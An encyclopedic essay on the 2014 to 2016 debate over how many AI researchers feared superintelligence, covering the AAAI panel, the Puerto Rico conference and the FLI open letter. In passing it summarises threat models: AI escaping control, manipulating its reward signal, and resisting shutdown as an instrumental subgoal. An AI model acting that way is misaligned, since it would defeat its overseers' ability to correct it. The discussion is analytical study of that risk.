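# Lists of AI researchers concerned about advanced AI risk as evidence of expert opinion, 2015 to 2016

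## The dispute over whether AI researchers were worried

In 2014 and 2015, a public argument about whether artificial intelligence (AI) might one day destroy humanity became partly an argument about who believed it might. Several famous people outside the field had warned of the danger. Journalists and some AI researchers replied that the people who build AI did not share the fear. Those who did share it responded by naming researchers who had attended a conference, signed an open letter or said something alarming on the record. Both sides appealed to the opinion of AI researchers, mostly without measuring it.

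In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including social skills. The definition leaves open what such an intellect runs on and whether it is conscious. In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom defined an existential risk as one whose outcome would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. Human extinction fits this definition, but even a terrible conventional world war does not if humanity later recovers.

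### The warnings

Bostrom brought the two ideas together in *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* (2014), a dense book that became a best-seller (*The Philosopher of Doomsday*, The New Yorker, 2015). Miles Brundage summarized its argument in a review for an academic journal, *Taking superintelligence seriously* (2015). Software has advantages over brains because people can copy it, edit it and give it more memory. Machines that reached human ability might therefore go far past it, perhaps quickly, though Bostrom did not exclude a slow climb. Greater intelligence would not ensure good aims, because almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal (the orthogonality thesis). Staying in existence and acquiring resources are also useful for almost any final goal (the instrumental convergence thesis). A superintelligence with a carelessly specified goal would therefore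 be dangerous even without malice. For example, Bostrom's colleague Stuart Armstrong imagined that a machine told to keep people "safe and happy" might "entomb everyone in concrete coffins on heroin drips".

The case for concern does not require AI to arrive soon. Brundage complained that many articles rebutting Bostrom's admirers focused on the limits of current AI, when Bostrom had argued in his book that making advanced AI safe could be hard enough to justify starting decades ahead. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit working on the problem, wrote in the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* that he and Bostrom both expected human-level AI later than AI scientists tended to. There were also substantive objections. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Brundage quotes, thought intelligence was a bundle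 of many separate skills with no single place to improve it, so he did not see how one project could outpace the rest of the world.

Most people first heard the idea from more famous figures. In May 2014, the physicist Stephen Hawking published an article in The Independent, *Stephen Hawking*, with Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. They wrote that creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last, yet hardly anyone outside a few non-profit institutes was doing serious research on the dangers. That December, in the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*, he said more bluntly that full AI "could spell the end of the human race".

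Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, recommended Bostrom's book on Twitter in August 2014 and added that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". In October he told an audience at MIT that AI was probably humanity's biggest existential threat and that its makers were "summoning the demon", according to Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014). He was also inclined to support some regulatory oversight. In January 2015 he committed $10 million to research on keeping AI beneficial. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit, was to administer the grants.

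Answering questions on Reddit on 28 January 2015, Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates also placed himself "in the camp that is concerned about super intelligence" and said he did not understand why some people were not concerned. Engadget's *Bill Gates doesn't get why we're not worried about super intelligent AI* (2015) reprinted the answer. Gates expected superintelligence to become a concern a few decades after machines had taken over many jobs. A week earlier, he had said that he did not want to "stop things or slow things down".

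Critics emphasized that Hawking, Musk and Gates were not AI researchers. But Russell, one of Hawking's three co-authors, was an AI researcher. He was a computer scientist at Berkeley and had co-written the field's standard textbook, though the article's headline named only Hawking.

### The reply

Two days after Gates's answer, the journalist Erik Sofge published the best-known rebuttal, Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015). Sofge had asked four people about superintelligence: Dileep George and D. Scott Phoenix, the founders of the AI start-up Vicarious; Yann LeCun, Facebook's director of AI research; and Yoshua Bengio, who led a machine learning laboratory at the University of Montreal. He wrote that he had chosen them for their research history, not for opinions they had already published, and he printed their answers with little or no editing.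 He concluded that "genuine A.I. researchers" were "not worried about superintelligence sneaking up on them, now or in the future", and that they saw it as a "low-priority research topic".

The article was more careful than most other coverage at the time, but it relied on four people, two of them from one company, and at least one was more guarded than the headline. In an answer that Brundage partly reprinted, Bengio said that AI research might one day hit a wall of exponentially growing complexity, in which case superintelligence in Bostrom's sense might never come. He added that nobody yet knew enough to offer more than "informed guesses".

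Erik Sherman's *Many scientists dismiss the fear of robots* (2015), in *Fortune*, also contrasted Gates, Hawking and Musk with five calmer people, though one of the five was an economist and another an ethicist. In May, the technologist Ramez Naam wrote in *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015), on Marginal Revolution, that as far as he knew none of the three had worked substantially with AI. He then quoted four people who had. Together, Sofge, Sherman and Naam presented nine people from AI research or the AI industry as unworried. Two of the nine appeared twice. Naam took LeCun's words from Sofge, and his quotation from Michael Littman of Brown University had already run in *Fortune*.

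Some of those quoted were also denying claims Bostrom had not made. Littman called it unrealistic to dread computers "suddenly waking up and turning on us". Andrew Ng, chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, said that most people he talked to did not think the field was on a path to "sentience and consciousness". Bostrom's argument requires neither, so a researcher could sincerely say these things without having a settled view of his argument. Others disputed the argument directly. Jeff Hawkins, co-founder of the machine-intelligence company Numenta, told *Fortune*'s readers that there would be no intelligence explosion (a runaway in which machines design ever more capable machines) and no existential threat. Littman (2015) also went further in *Rise of the Machines*, calling a world in which superintelligent machines enslave or destroy people "purely science fiction".

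The blogger Scott Alexander answered Naam with his own list in Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk*. He thought the critics had changed their objection. He recalled that around 2007 they had said only "random Internet crackpots" believed in the danger, and that after Gates, Hawking and Musk voiced concern, they complained instead that no real experts did.

### The AAAI panel of 2008–09

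One earlier attempt to say what the field thought began in 2008, when the president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society for AI researchers, convened a Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Bart Selman of Cornell co-chaired the panel. AAAI lists 25 members, including Ng and Oren Etzioni, whom Naam later quoted as a sceptic. After months of discussion by email and telephone, the panel met on 21 and 22 February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had gathered in 1975 to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA.

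The chairs liked the symbolism of the location but did not want to take the comparison with the biologists' meeting too far. The biologists had met in a hurry, during a moratorium on their own experiments. Horvitz and Selman (2009) wrote in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* that AI had progressed gradually and that its scientists openly called the pace somewhat disappointing.

One subgroup looked at the pace of progress and the fear of losing control, another at shorter-term problems such as privacy and criminal uses of AI, and a third at ethics and law. The chairs reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a "coming singularity" and large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems. The group suggested telling the public how unlikely the radical outcomes were and why scientists felt comfortable. But the panelists also felt that more research on understanding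 and verifying the behaviour of complex systems would be valuable, to reduce surprises. Some wanted technical work to define "intelligence explosion" better, to help judge how likely one was and what risks it carried.

The chairs' interim summary of the AAAI president's panel is decent evidence, for its date, that prominent AI researchers were unalarmed. The members were well known in the field and had months to think, longer than researchers get when a journalist phones. But the panel was not a sample of the profession, and the summary recorded no vote and no count of dissenters. There was some dissent. David McAllester, who chaired the subgroup on control, later appeared on Alexander's list of concerned researchers.

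Researchers' views also changed over time. In *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides looking back on the panel five years later, Selman recalled a general feeling in 2008–09 that the subject deserved careful study but no urgent action, and that the warnings, which came from outside AI, were too alarmist. He had since seen a "change in sentiment among a good fraction of AI researchers", which he attributed mainly to machine perception finally beginning to work. He added that there was still no consensus on what to do. In January 2015, however, Selman told Sofge that AI taking over was "not that big of a worry for us", and that investigating it was a job for "a few people". Those remarks are compatible with the slides only if being "worried" can mean several things.

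### Which claim, and how much concern

Sofge's interview with Selman appeared in Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015), two weeks before the article about Gates. In the open letter, Sofge granted that some AI researchers were extremely concerned about superintelligence, but he placed them "in the extreme minority" without giving a figure.

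That passage contains two claims that need different evidence. The first is an existence claim, that at least some serious AI researchers hold a view. A few clear cases prove it, and Russell's case alone was substantial evidence. The second is a prevalence claim, that a stated share of AI researchers hold the view. A list of names cannot establish this, however long it is, without some idea of how many researchers there are and what the rest of them think. "AI researchers are not worried" can mean that none are or that few are, and a list of worried professors refutes only the first reading.

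The experts could also be wrong. Muehlhauser, who was himself arguing for concern, pointed out that AI scientists are experts at building practical systems, have no special training in long-range forecasting and have a mixed record of predicting progress in their own field. This weakens their reassurances as much as their warnings. Replying to a commenter, Alexander worried that people would discount everyone's opinion, because anyone who dismisses outsiders as ignorant and researchers as biased has ruled out trusting anybody.

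Concern itself comes in degrees. Five claims were in play, and people often slid from one to another:

1. Superintelligence is possible.
2. It could be catastrophic.
3. The chance of catastrophe is not negligible.
4. Research on the problem should start now.
5. That research should be a top priority.

A researcher who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 100 might want a few good people working on the risk today and still think most of the money should go to making existing systems secure and reliable. That researcher would accept the first four claims and reject the fifth.

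Sofge's phrase "low-priority research topic" contradicts only the last item on this list. One person could also accept some items and not others. Horvitz, for example, favoured early work while thinking the danger remote. In *Fortune* he said he fundamentally did not think a loss of control over AI would happen. Alexander found an American radio interview in which Horvitz said the stakes were high enough to justify time and effort "even if there was a low, small chance". A writer from either camp could therefore quote him accurately.

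### What a name is worth as evidence

The likelihood ratio is a measure of how strongly a piece of evidence favours a hypothesis. It states how much more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false:

likelihood ratio = P(evidence, if the hypothesis is true) ÷ P(evidence, if the hypothesis is false)

The odds one should give the hypothesis after seeing the evidence are the earlier odds multiplied by this ratio. A ratio of 10 turns even odds into ten to one, while a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged because the evidence was equally likely either way.

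Suppose, with invented figures, that either a tenth or half of AI researchers are worried. A journalist picks four at random and finds that none are worried. The probability of this is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, if a tenth are worried, and 0.5⁴, or about 0.06, if half are. The result is therefore a little over 10 times as likely if the lower figure is correct. If the journalist instead keeps calling until four unworried researchers turn up, and prints only those, the result is equally likely under either figure. This is selective citation, which means quoting people because of what they said without reporting how many others said otherwise or said nothing. By his own account, Sofge was closer to the random caller, although business partners are hardly independent draws and he did not say how many people he had approached.

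The same test applies to the other side's names, and the result depends on what each person did. Attending a conference is weak evidence by itself, because people also go out of curiosity or to disagree. A signature is public, but it endorses wording that somebody else chose, and mild wording, like that of the open letter FLI published in January 2015, is easier for an unworried person to sign. A quotation uses the researcher's own words, but the compiler selects them. A survey comes closest to showing how common a view is, since everyone gets the same question, but only some people reply. Alexander conceded that researchers who took human-level AI seriously may have been more likely to answer the 2014 survey by Vincent Müller and Bostrom, which he cited in support of his own case.

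## The Puerto Rico conference of January 2015

FLI held its first conference, "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges", in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. About eighty people came, including Musk, Bostrom, the president of AAAI and the three founders of DeepMind, the AI company that Google had bought in 2014. The conference showed that leading AI researchers were willing to discuss superintelligence with people who feared it, but it is much harder to tell how many of the researchers shared that fear.

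### Organisers, funders and programme

Nine of the eleven people on the scientific organising committee worked in AI. The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists Russell and Google's Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook together; Horvitz and Selman, who had chaired the AAAI panel; Francesca Rossi, president of the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence; Murray Shanahan, a roboticist at Imperial College London; and DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. The other two were the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who had co-founded FLI.

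The funders already believed that AI could be dangerous. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, supported the conference together with FLI and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), both of which he had co-founded. CRASSH, a Cambridge research centre for the humanities and social sciences, credited the funding to Tallinn alone and described the conference as private.

The organisers said they wanted to find research directions that would increase the benefits of AI and avoid its pitfalls. They did not set out to judge how dangerous AI was. Four three-hour sessions followed a morning of overview talks, including one by the reinforcement learning pioneer Richard Sutton. Each session typically had a few 20-minute talks and then a panel. Three of them covered jobs and the economy, how and when people might create human-level AI, and law and ethics, from liability for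 self-driving cars to military systems.

The Sunday afternoon session covered superintelligence and was titled "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" Bostrom, Selman, Tallinn and Musk spoke. The panel included Legg, Shanahan, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and Vernor Vinge, a science fiction author and retired computer scientist. The panelists were to discuss what would probably follow an intelligence explosion, whether people could contain a superintelligent system and whether a "friendly" AI was feasible. Hanson, the economist who doubted that one project could outpace the world, also attended the conference but sat on the economics panel.

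The programme was so broad that people could accept an invitation without any view on human extinction. Heather Roff, who studied the ethics of war, went to speak about autonomous weapons, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Artificial intelligence research call* (2015).

FLI kept journalists out and applied the Chatham House rule, which normally lets participants repeat what they heard as long as they do not reveal who said it. FLI described a stricter version, in which nobody's talks or statements would be shared without that person's permission. Most speakers later posted their talks, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI conference* (2015), but the panels and the breakout groups on the beach remained private.

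Reporters had to work from interviews. Wired's report, which CBN Brasil reposted as *AI Has Arrived, and That Really Worries the World's Brightest Minds* (2015), quoted two AI researchers from the organising committee, and both sounded less alarmed than the headline. Selman said that computer vision and speech recognition were starting to work, which made it "more urgent to look at this issue". Shanahan thought more ordinary worries than a destructive super-mind needed attention within a few years.

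### Who attended

The Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2015) contains short biographies of 77 participants. The count below puts each person in one category, based on the main job in their biography. Founders and staff of FLI, CSER, MIRI and Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford count as working on AI risk, whatever their training, as does anyone else whose main work was AI safety. "AI research or development" includes doctoral students and people building AI in companies.

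| Main job | Participants | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| AI research or development | 31 | Russell, Hassabis, Sutton |
| AI risk | 18 | Bostrom, Tegmark, Yudkowsky |
| Business | 10 | Musk, several Google managers |
| Economics | 4 | Brynjolfsson, Hanson |
| Law | 3 | Google's general counsel |
| Physics | 1 | Marin Soljačić of MIT |
| Other | 10 | philosophers, a neuroscientist, Vinge |

AI researchers and developers were the largest group, with 31 people, or 40% of the list. Eight of them are borderline cases. Suleyman and Scott Phoenix of Vicarious, for example, had founded AI companies, but their biographies include no AI research of their own, and Margaret Boden was a cognitive scientist.

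AI research and AI risk also overlap. Russell, whom the table counts as an AI researcher, sat on CSER's advisory board. Richard Mallah, who ran AI research at a software firm, was a member of FLI. The table puts Michael Vassar, a former head of the organisation that became MIRI, under "other" because he had moved to a medical research company. Counting participants by training would put at least five in physics instead of one, because two of FLI's founders, Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, were physicists and two other participants had physics doctorates.

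The list is also incomplete. FLI's caption to the group photograph has 79 names, seven of which are missing from the biographies. Horvitz and Norvig were on the organising committee but appear in neither place. LeCun, Bengio and Ng, three of the researchers whom journalists would soon quote as unworried, are also missing from both, and the list doesn't show whether they declined or were never invited.

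### What attendance shows

The invitations partly reflected who already knew whom. In his conference talk, Tallinn described approaching Hassabis after a presentation in early 2011, which led to an investment in DeepMind and a seat on its board. In February 2014, Russell discussed AI risk with the charity evaluator GiveWell and Jacob Steinhardt, a doctoral student. GiveWell's *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014) ends with a list of four other people to talk to: Horvitz, Selman, Shanahan and Bostrom. Ten months later, the first three were on the organising committee and Bostrom was a speaker. Steinhardt also attended. This is not improper, and most small conferences come together the same way, but it makes the guest list a poor guide to opinion in the profession.

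Even among the people invited, attendance is weak evidence of what a person believed. If, to use invented figures, 90% of worried researchers and 60% of unworried ones would accept an invitation, the likelihood ratio is 1.5, which moves even odds only to three to two. The true acceptance rates are unknown, but unworried researchers had plenty of reasons to go, such as meeting Musk and the founders of DeepMind, discussing the future of their field, or arguing with Bostrom in person.

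Some participants also appeared on lists of researchers who were not worried about advanced AI. Dileep George of Vicarious spoke in the session on human-level AI, and his co-founder Phoenix sat on the economics panel. By the end of the month, Sofge had cited both in print as examples of AI researchers who were not worried about superintelligence. Counting Horvitz, whom *Fortune* quoted, three of the nine unworried people cited by Sofge, Sherman and Naam had attended the conference or helped to organise it.

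Horvitz did not think this was a contradiction. In April he said on Science Friday, an American radio programme, that he and Gates agreed that the issues needed attention, and that the press had exaggerated their differences. He also remained "largely optimistic" about what AI would do for humanity. *Russell, Horvitz, and Tegmark on Science Friday* (Galef, 2015) reprinted his remarks on FLI's website.

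Opinion in the field may well have changed between the AAAI panel of 2008–09 and the 2015 conference, but comparing the two meetings doesn't show by how much. Horvitz and Selman helped to lead both. The panel was sceptical, while the conference produced a list of research priorities and a letter calling for that research. But the panel had also wanted more research, and the conference issued no opinion on how likely an intelligence explosion was. Nearly a quarter of the people on the Puerto Rico list also already worked on AI risk.

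By January 2015, the president of AAAI, the heads of a leading AI laboratory and the researchers who wrote the field's main textbook were willing to be publicly associated with a meeting that had superintelligence on its programme. This is good evidence against the view that only outsiders thought the subject worth discussing.

### Russell's report of private concern

A count of public statements would miss researchers who worried in private. Russell said he was finding that "senior people in the field who have never publicly evinced any concern before" privately thought the issue needed to be taken very seriously, and the sooner the better.

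Russell's remark predates the Puerto Rico conference, but Slate Star Codex quoted it in May 2015 without a date or a setting, so readers could easily have taken it for a report from there. MIRI's *Christof Koch and Stuart Russell on machine superintelligence* reprints the exchange, which comes from a Science Friday discussion prompted by the 2014 film *Transcendence*. Russell was describing a meeting he had just organised in Paris, alongside a major conference. He claimed only that some senior people were privately concerned, and in the same interview he compared most AI researchers to the film's scientists, who just want to make machines intelligent and are busy with the next puzzle.

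There is good reason to think some researchers kept quiet. Russell had told GiveWell that AI risk had long been a subject for science fiction and a fringe of the AI community, usually people without strong technical credentials. He said some researchers still did not consider it a serious subject. Others saw warnings as an attack on their field by people afraid of technology. A researcher who spoke up therefore risked looking credulous and disloyal. Andrew Davison, a professor of robot vision at Imperial College London, felt some of this pressure. When he wrote on his website that he took the idea of superhuman AI very seriously, he described this as "going out on a limb" among proper scientists.

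Russell also gave GiveWell a reason for silence other than hidden worry. Most experts were working on problems that mattered in the near future, and thinking about distant risks would have taken time away from that work. An outside observer cannot easily tell whether a silent researcher is too busy to have formed an opinion or is frightened and protecting a reputation. If worried researchers tend to stay quiet, silence is weaker evidence that a researcher is unworried, but it is still not evidence of worry.

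Russell was well placed to hear private views, and he had reported indifference when he met it. A workshop he ran in the late 1990s, "The Big Picture", gave him the impression that most people in the field were not interested in the long-term effects of major advances. This makes his later report more believable, but he gave no names or numbers, and he was talking about people he had met through his own meeting. Some may have been polite to a distinguished colleague who cared about the subject. "Taking the issue seriously" could also mean anything from wanting a few good papers on it to fearing extinction.

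Confidentiality at the Puerto Rico conference may have helped cautious people speak honestly, but it also prevented outsiders from checking who had said what, or how many had agreed. Publishing totals without names would have avoided part of the problem. Christof Koch, the neuroscientist who appeared with Russell in the *Transcendence* discussion and later went to Puerto Rico, described a poll of this kind at a meeting of physicists, who ranked runaway AI and "grey goo" (self-copying nanomachines that consume everything) just behind nuclear war among the biggest existential threats. FLI's published account of its conference includes no such poll.

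### Musk's gift and the grant applications

FLI announced Musk's $10 million gift on 15 January, ten days after the conference ended. Robohub published the announcement as *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015), in which Musk cited the opinion of "all these leading AI researchers" as a reason for the gift. But Musk had been warning about AI for months, so the researchers are very unlikely to have convinced him of the danger. The donation is evidence of what Musk believed, and adds nothing to what the researchers' own actions had already shown about them.

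The applications are more informative, because applying took effort. FLI opened the competition to anyone, in universities, industry or elsewhere. CSER (2015) explained that most of the money would go to technical AI research and the rest to related work in fields such as economics, law, ethics and policy. About 300 research groups had applied by the end of March, according to Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015).

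Applying for a grant takes more effort than signing a letter, since a group has to think of a project and describe it. But an initial proposal needed only 300 to 1,000 words, according to *Request for proposals for Musk FLI AI research grants* (2015), a post on a forum for effective altruists. The Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI* reports that FLI eventually funded 37 projects, including a $136,000 study of how to keep autonomous weapons under human control. If there were about 300 applicants, roughly one in eight succeeded, and an application for a $136,000 grant would have had an expected value of about $17,000. Applicants could not have known the odds, but they did know that $10 million was available.

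The subject matter was also broad enough to suit people who never thought about superintelligence. The research priorities from the conference included checking that software meets its specification, protecting AI systems from attack, and studying the law on autonomous vehicles. A specialist in software verification could apply in good conscience while agreeing entirely with Sofge.

Not all the applicants were new to the subject. The forum post encouraged effective altruists, many of whom were already interested in existential risk, to apply and to tell their friends. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) reported that Bostrom's institute and CSER won a joint grant of £1 million in July. Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker, funded it. The total of 300 therefore includes people the conference may have persuaded, people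 who were already persuaded, and people who wanted funding for work they would have liked to do anyway. It shows that many researchers were willing to do this kind of work once somebody offered to pay for it.

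## What the 2015 open letter said and who signed it

FLI published its open letter, "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence", on 11 January 2015, six days after the end of the Puerto Rico conference, where it had circulated. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) reprinted the full text the same day. The letter has four paragraphs and fewer than 500 words. The signers asked for more research on making AI systems do what people want but did not describe what might happen otherwise.

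### The text, claim by claim

The letter opens with a short history. For about 20 years, AI researchers had concentrated on "intelligent agents", systems that perceive and act in some environment. Intelligence here means the ability to make good decisions, plans or inferences. The researchers had succeeded at tasks such as speech recognition and machine translation. Once these technologies became profitable, even small improvements were worth large sums, which attracted more research funding.

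The table below compares the letter's claims that bear on the dispute with the five levels of concern: that superintelligence is possible (1), that it could be catastrophic (2), that the chance of catastrophe is not negligible (3), that research should start now (4), and that this research should be a top priority (5).

| Claim in the letter | Level it commits a signer to |
|---|---|
| By "broad consensus", AI is making steady progress and will probably affect society more and more | None |
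| The potential benefits are huge and might include an end to disease and poverty | None |
| It is important to research how to get the benefits "while avoiding potential pitfalls" | 4, but only if "pitfalls" include catastrophe |
| Progress makes it timely to work on AI's benefit to society as well as on its capabilities | 4, loosely |
| AI systems "must do what we want them to do" | None |
| Research on making AI robust and beneficial is important and timely, and people can pursue it today | 4, loosely |

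The letter matches level 4 only loosely, because that level concerns research on the danger from superintelligence, while the letter covers anything that makes AI "robust and beneficial". Someone who cared only about software faults in self-driving cars could agree with every sentence of the letter and still reject levels 1 to 3. Level 5 is absent from the letter. The signers wanted this work done alongside research on capabilities and did not rank it against anything else.

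The letter's passage on benefits comes closest to level 1. It says that nobody can predict what people might achieve when AI tools magnify human intelligence. Read literally, this is a hope about what people could do with better tools, and it doesn't depend on a machine being smarter than its makers.

The letter does not contain the words "superintelligence", "extinction", "risk", "danger", "threat" or "safety", and "control" appears only in "control theory", a branch of engineering. Its only explicit reference to the distant future is a mention of the AAAI panel of 2008–09.

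### The research priorities document

The letter came with a longer attachment, which Russell drafted with Tegmark and Daniel Dewey, a researcher at Bostrom's institute. The 23 January edition, *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015), has about eight pages of text before the references, including roughly three and a half on short-term research and three on long-term research. The three thanked many people for feedback, including Horvitz, Selman, Hassabis, Muehlhauser and Dileep George.

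Much of the short-term part has little to do with computer science. The authors proposed forecasting which jobs machines would take over and studying policies such as a basic income. They asked who should be liable when a self-driving car crashes. If such cars halved the roughly 40,000 annual US road deaths, they wrote, the manufacturers might receive 20,000 lawsuits instead of 20,000 thank-you notes. They also raised questions about privacy and whether a ban on autonomous weapons could work.

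The technical proposals fall under four headings:

- **Verification:** did the engineers build the system right?
- **Validity:** did they build the right system?
- **Security:** can they keep outsiders from manipulating it?
- **Control:** if they built it wrong, can they still fix it once it is running?

A system can pass the first test, verification, and still fail the second. Verification yields a proof of the form "if the environment satisfies φ, then the behaviour satisfies ψ". The proof is no help if φ is false in the real world, or if ψ is not what people wanted. Russell and Norvig's textbook illustrates a bad ψ with a robot vacuum cleaner whose task is to clean up as much dirt as possible. If it can empty its container, it will repeatedly dump the same dirt and clean it up again. This is a harmless version of the carelessly specified goal that Bostrom feared, and it helps explain how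 people who disagreed about superintelligence could share a research agenda.

AI researchers had also wanted safe machines before the letter. The attachment quotes a 1994 paper in which Daniel Weld and Etzioni, one of Naam's sceptics, argued that society would reject autonomous agents unless there was a credible way to make them safe.

In its long-term section, "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" argues that extra research is justified now if AI researchers have a non-negligible chance of building systems that surpass people at most cognitive tasks in the foreseeable future, a goal some of them hold. It notes that estimates of this chance vary widely but suggests that few researchers would confidently call it negligible, given the record of such predictions. In 1933, for example, the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine". The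 paper compares the research to home insurance, which is worth a modest sum even though the house will probably not burn down.

The comparison leaves out a step. A fire is a loss, whereas the probability under discussion is that of researchers succeeding. Let *p* be the probability that they build such a system, *q* the probability that it then causes a disaster, *L* the size of the loss and *r* the fraction of the risk that the research would remove. Research costing *C* is worthwhile, on this ground alone, if

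*p* × *q* × *r* × *L* > *C*

The authors explicitly argued only that *p* was not negligible, which is close to level 1. Level 3 concerns the overall chance of catastrophe, *p* × *q*, and they did not estimate *q*.

They did give technical reasons to think that *q* is above zero. Very capable systems that learn from rewards might manipulate the reward signal instead of doing their task. Nobody knew how to write down human preferences completely, and even giving a system the literal law as its goal would work badly, because lawmakers assume that people will apply the law flexibly. The pages on control are closest to Bostrom's argument, because they treat avoiding shutdown and acquiring resources as natural subgoals. They also recommend work on "corrigible" systems, which would not resist shutdown or changes to their goals.

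"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence", the document attached to the letter, discusses the intelligence explosion last, mostly by quoting other people. It quotes the AAAI panel's statement of scepticism and its recommendation of further research, then Horvitz's outline for a long-running Stanford study of AI. In the outline, Horvitz raised the concern that superintelligences might escape human control and "threaten humanity", and asked whether such outcomes were possible. This is the closest that either the letter or the attachment comes to mentioning human extinction. The attachment suggests that new research could "extend or critique" the approaches of groups such as MIRI, so a sceptic could also have taken up the topic.

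### Whether a signature covered the attachment

Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, who wrote the open letter's attachment, thought that signing the letter meant supporting the attachment's research priorities. When they published the attachment under the same title in AI Magazine, AAAI's journal, they wrote that the letter had gathered nearly 7,000 signatures "in support of the research priorities outlined here" (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015). A copy they posted in February 2016 has the same phrase with a figure of over 8,000 (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016).

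The letter's wording supports a weaker reading. Its signers agreed that the attachment "gives many examples" of research that could help maximise AI's benefit to society. They could agree with this without accepting every example or the argument for including them.

The attachment also changed after people had signed. The University of Washington's *UW's Calo, Weld advocate research for 'robust, beneficial' artificial intelligence* (2015) reported hundreds of signers on 14 January, nine days before the date on the January edition. The later AI Magazine version included a new protest against people who called its agenda "anti-AI", and a new statement that AI researchers had a duty to ensure that AI's future impact was beneficial. Most of the technical content stayed the same, but the earliest signers cannot have endorsed the sentences added later.

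Some contemporary accounts confused the letter with its attachment. AFP's *Scientists urge artificial intelligence safety focus* (2015) listed indiscriminate weapons, the liabilities of self-driving cars and loss of control among the concerns "raised in the letter", although all three appear only in the attachment. The University of Washington presented the letter's closing sentence as the attachment's conclusion. The Oxford Martin School's *Ensuring artificial intelligence benefits humanity* (2015) described them as separate documents that FLI had released at the same time.

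A signature is therefore best read as approval of the general kind of research described in the attachment. Even a signer who agreed with the whole attachment would have accepted only level 4 and a hedged form of level 1, and would not have had to say how likely a catastrophe was.

### How many people signed

CSER counted over 70 signers on 11 January and called them "AI scientists and AI safety researchers", though it named Hawking and Musk among them. The Register (2015) put the number at about 150 the next day. CIO's *Tech industry wants to develop AI, smart machines sensibly* soon reported more than 1,000. The total had reached nearly 7,000 when AI Magazine printed the letter in its winter 2015 issue and had passed 8,000 by the following February. The Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), the letter's current page, shows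 11,251 signatures, but an older sentence below that count still gives the figure as over 8,000.

That page also dates the letter to 28 October 2015, but FLI's announcement, *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (Galef, 2015), is dated 11 January. The October date would wrongly place the letter months after Musk's gift and after the articles by Sofge, Naam and Alexander, all of which came later than the letter.

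The total number of signers is very weak evidence of what AI researchers thought, because anyone could sign. IFLScience pointed this out when the count was a little over a thousand, and noted that many signers gave no affiliation. AI Magazine's editor wrote in a note to the printed letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), that the signers included many AAAI Fellows, who hold an honour given to distinguished AI researchers. The signers also included journalists, artists, filmmakers, futurists and health-care professionals.

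The Future of Life Institute (FLI) says it checks signatures through email confirmation, filters for spam and duplicates, and staff review. It marks a signature as "verified" if it has been in direct contact with the signer or if the signer has announced the signature publicly. These steps help to show that a real person signed, but they don't test whether that person knows anything about AI. FLI gives no date for the procedure, so it may be newer than most of the signatures.

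FLI did not publish a breakdown of how many signers worked in AI. The 8,000 signatures would include 400 AI researchers if one signer in 20 worked in the field, and 4,000 if half did. Even an exact number would not support a claim about how common concern about AI risk was among researchers without some idea of how many had seen the letter and decided not to sign.

### The prominent names

The named signers are more informative than the total number of signatures. FLI's page lists 86 signers by name, and at least 50 of those were AI researchers, other computer scientists or people developing AI in companies. They included the sitting president of AAAI, Tom Dietterich, and several former presidents, among them Horvitz. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and Ilya Sutskever, then a researcher at Google, also signed. So did doctoral students and some people from well outside the field,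 such as the geneticist George Church and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak.

Ten of the 86 worked at MIRI or Bostrom's institute, and three more had founded CSER. Together they make up 15% of the list, compared with nearly a quarter of the published participants in Puerto Rico. The share depends on where the list is cut off. AI Magazine printed 112 early signers, including several FLI founders missing from the shorter list, and 22 of the 112, or about 20%, had founded or worked for an organisation concerned with existential risk.

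The signers also came from both sides of the public dispute. Six of the nine people from AI whom Sofge, Sherman and Naam presented as unworried are on FLI's list: LeCun, Bengio, Etzioni, Horvitz, George and Phoenix. Yudkowsky, who had spent years warning about superintelligence, signed the same four-paragraph letter. AI Magazine's suggested citation, Russell, Dietterich, Horvitz and colleagues (2015), lists the first ten signers, including George and Phoenix, as the letter's authors.

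### The headlines

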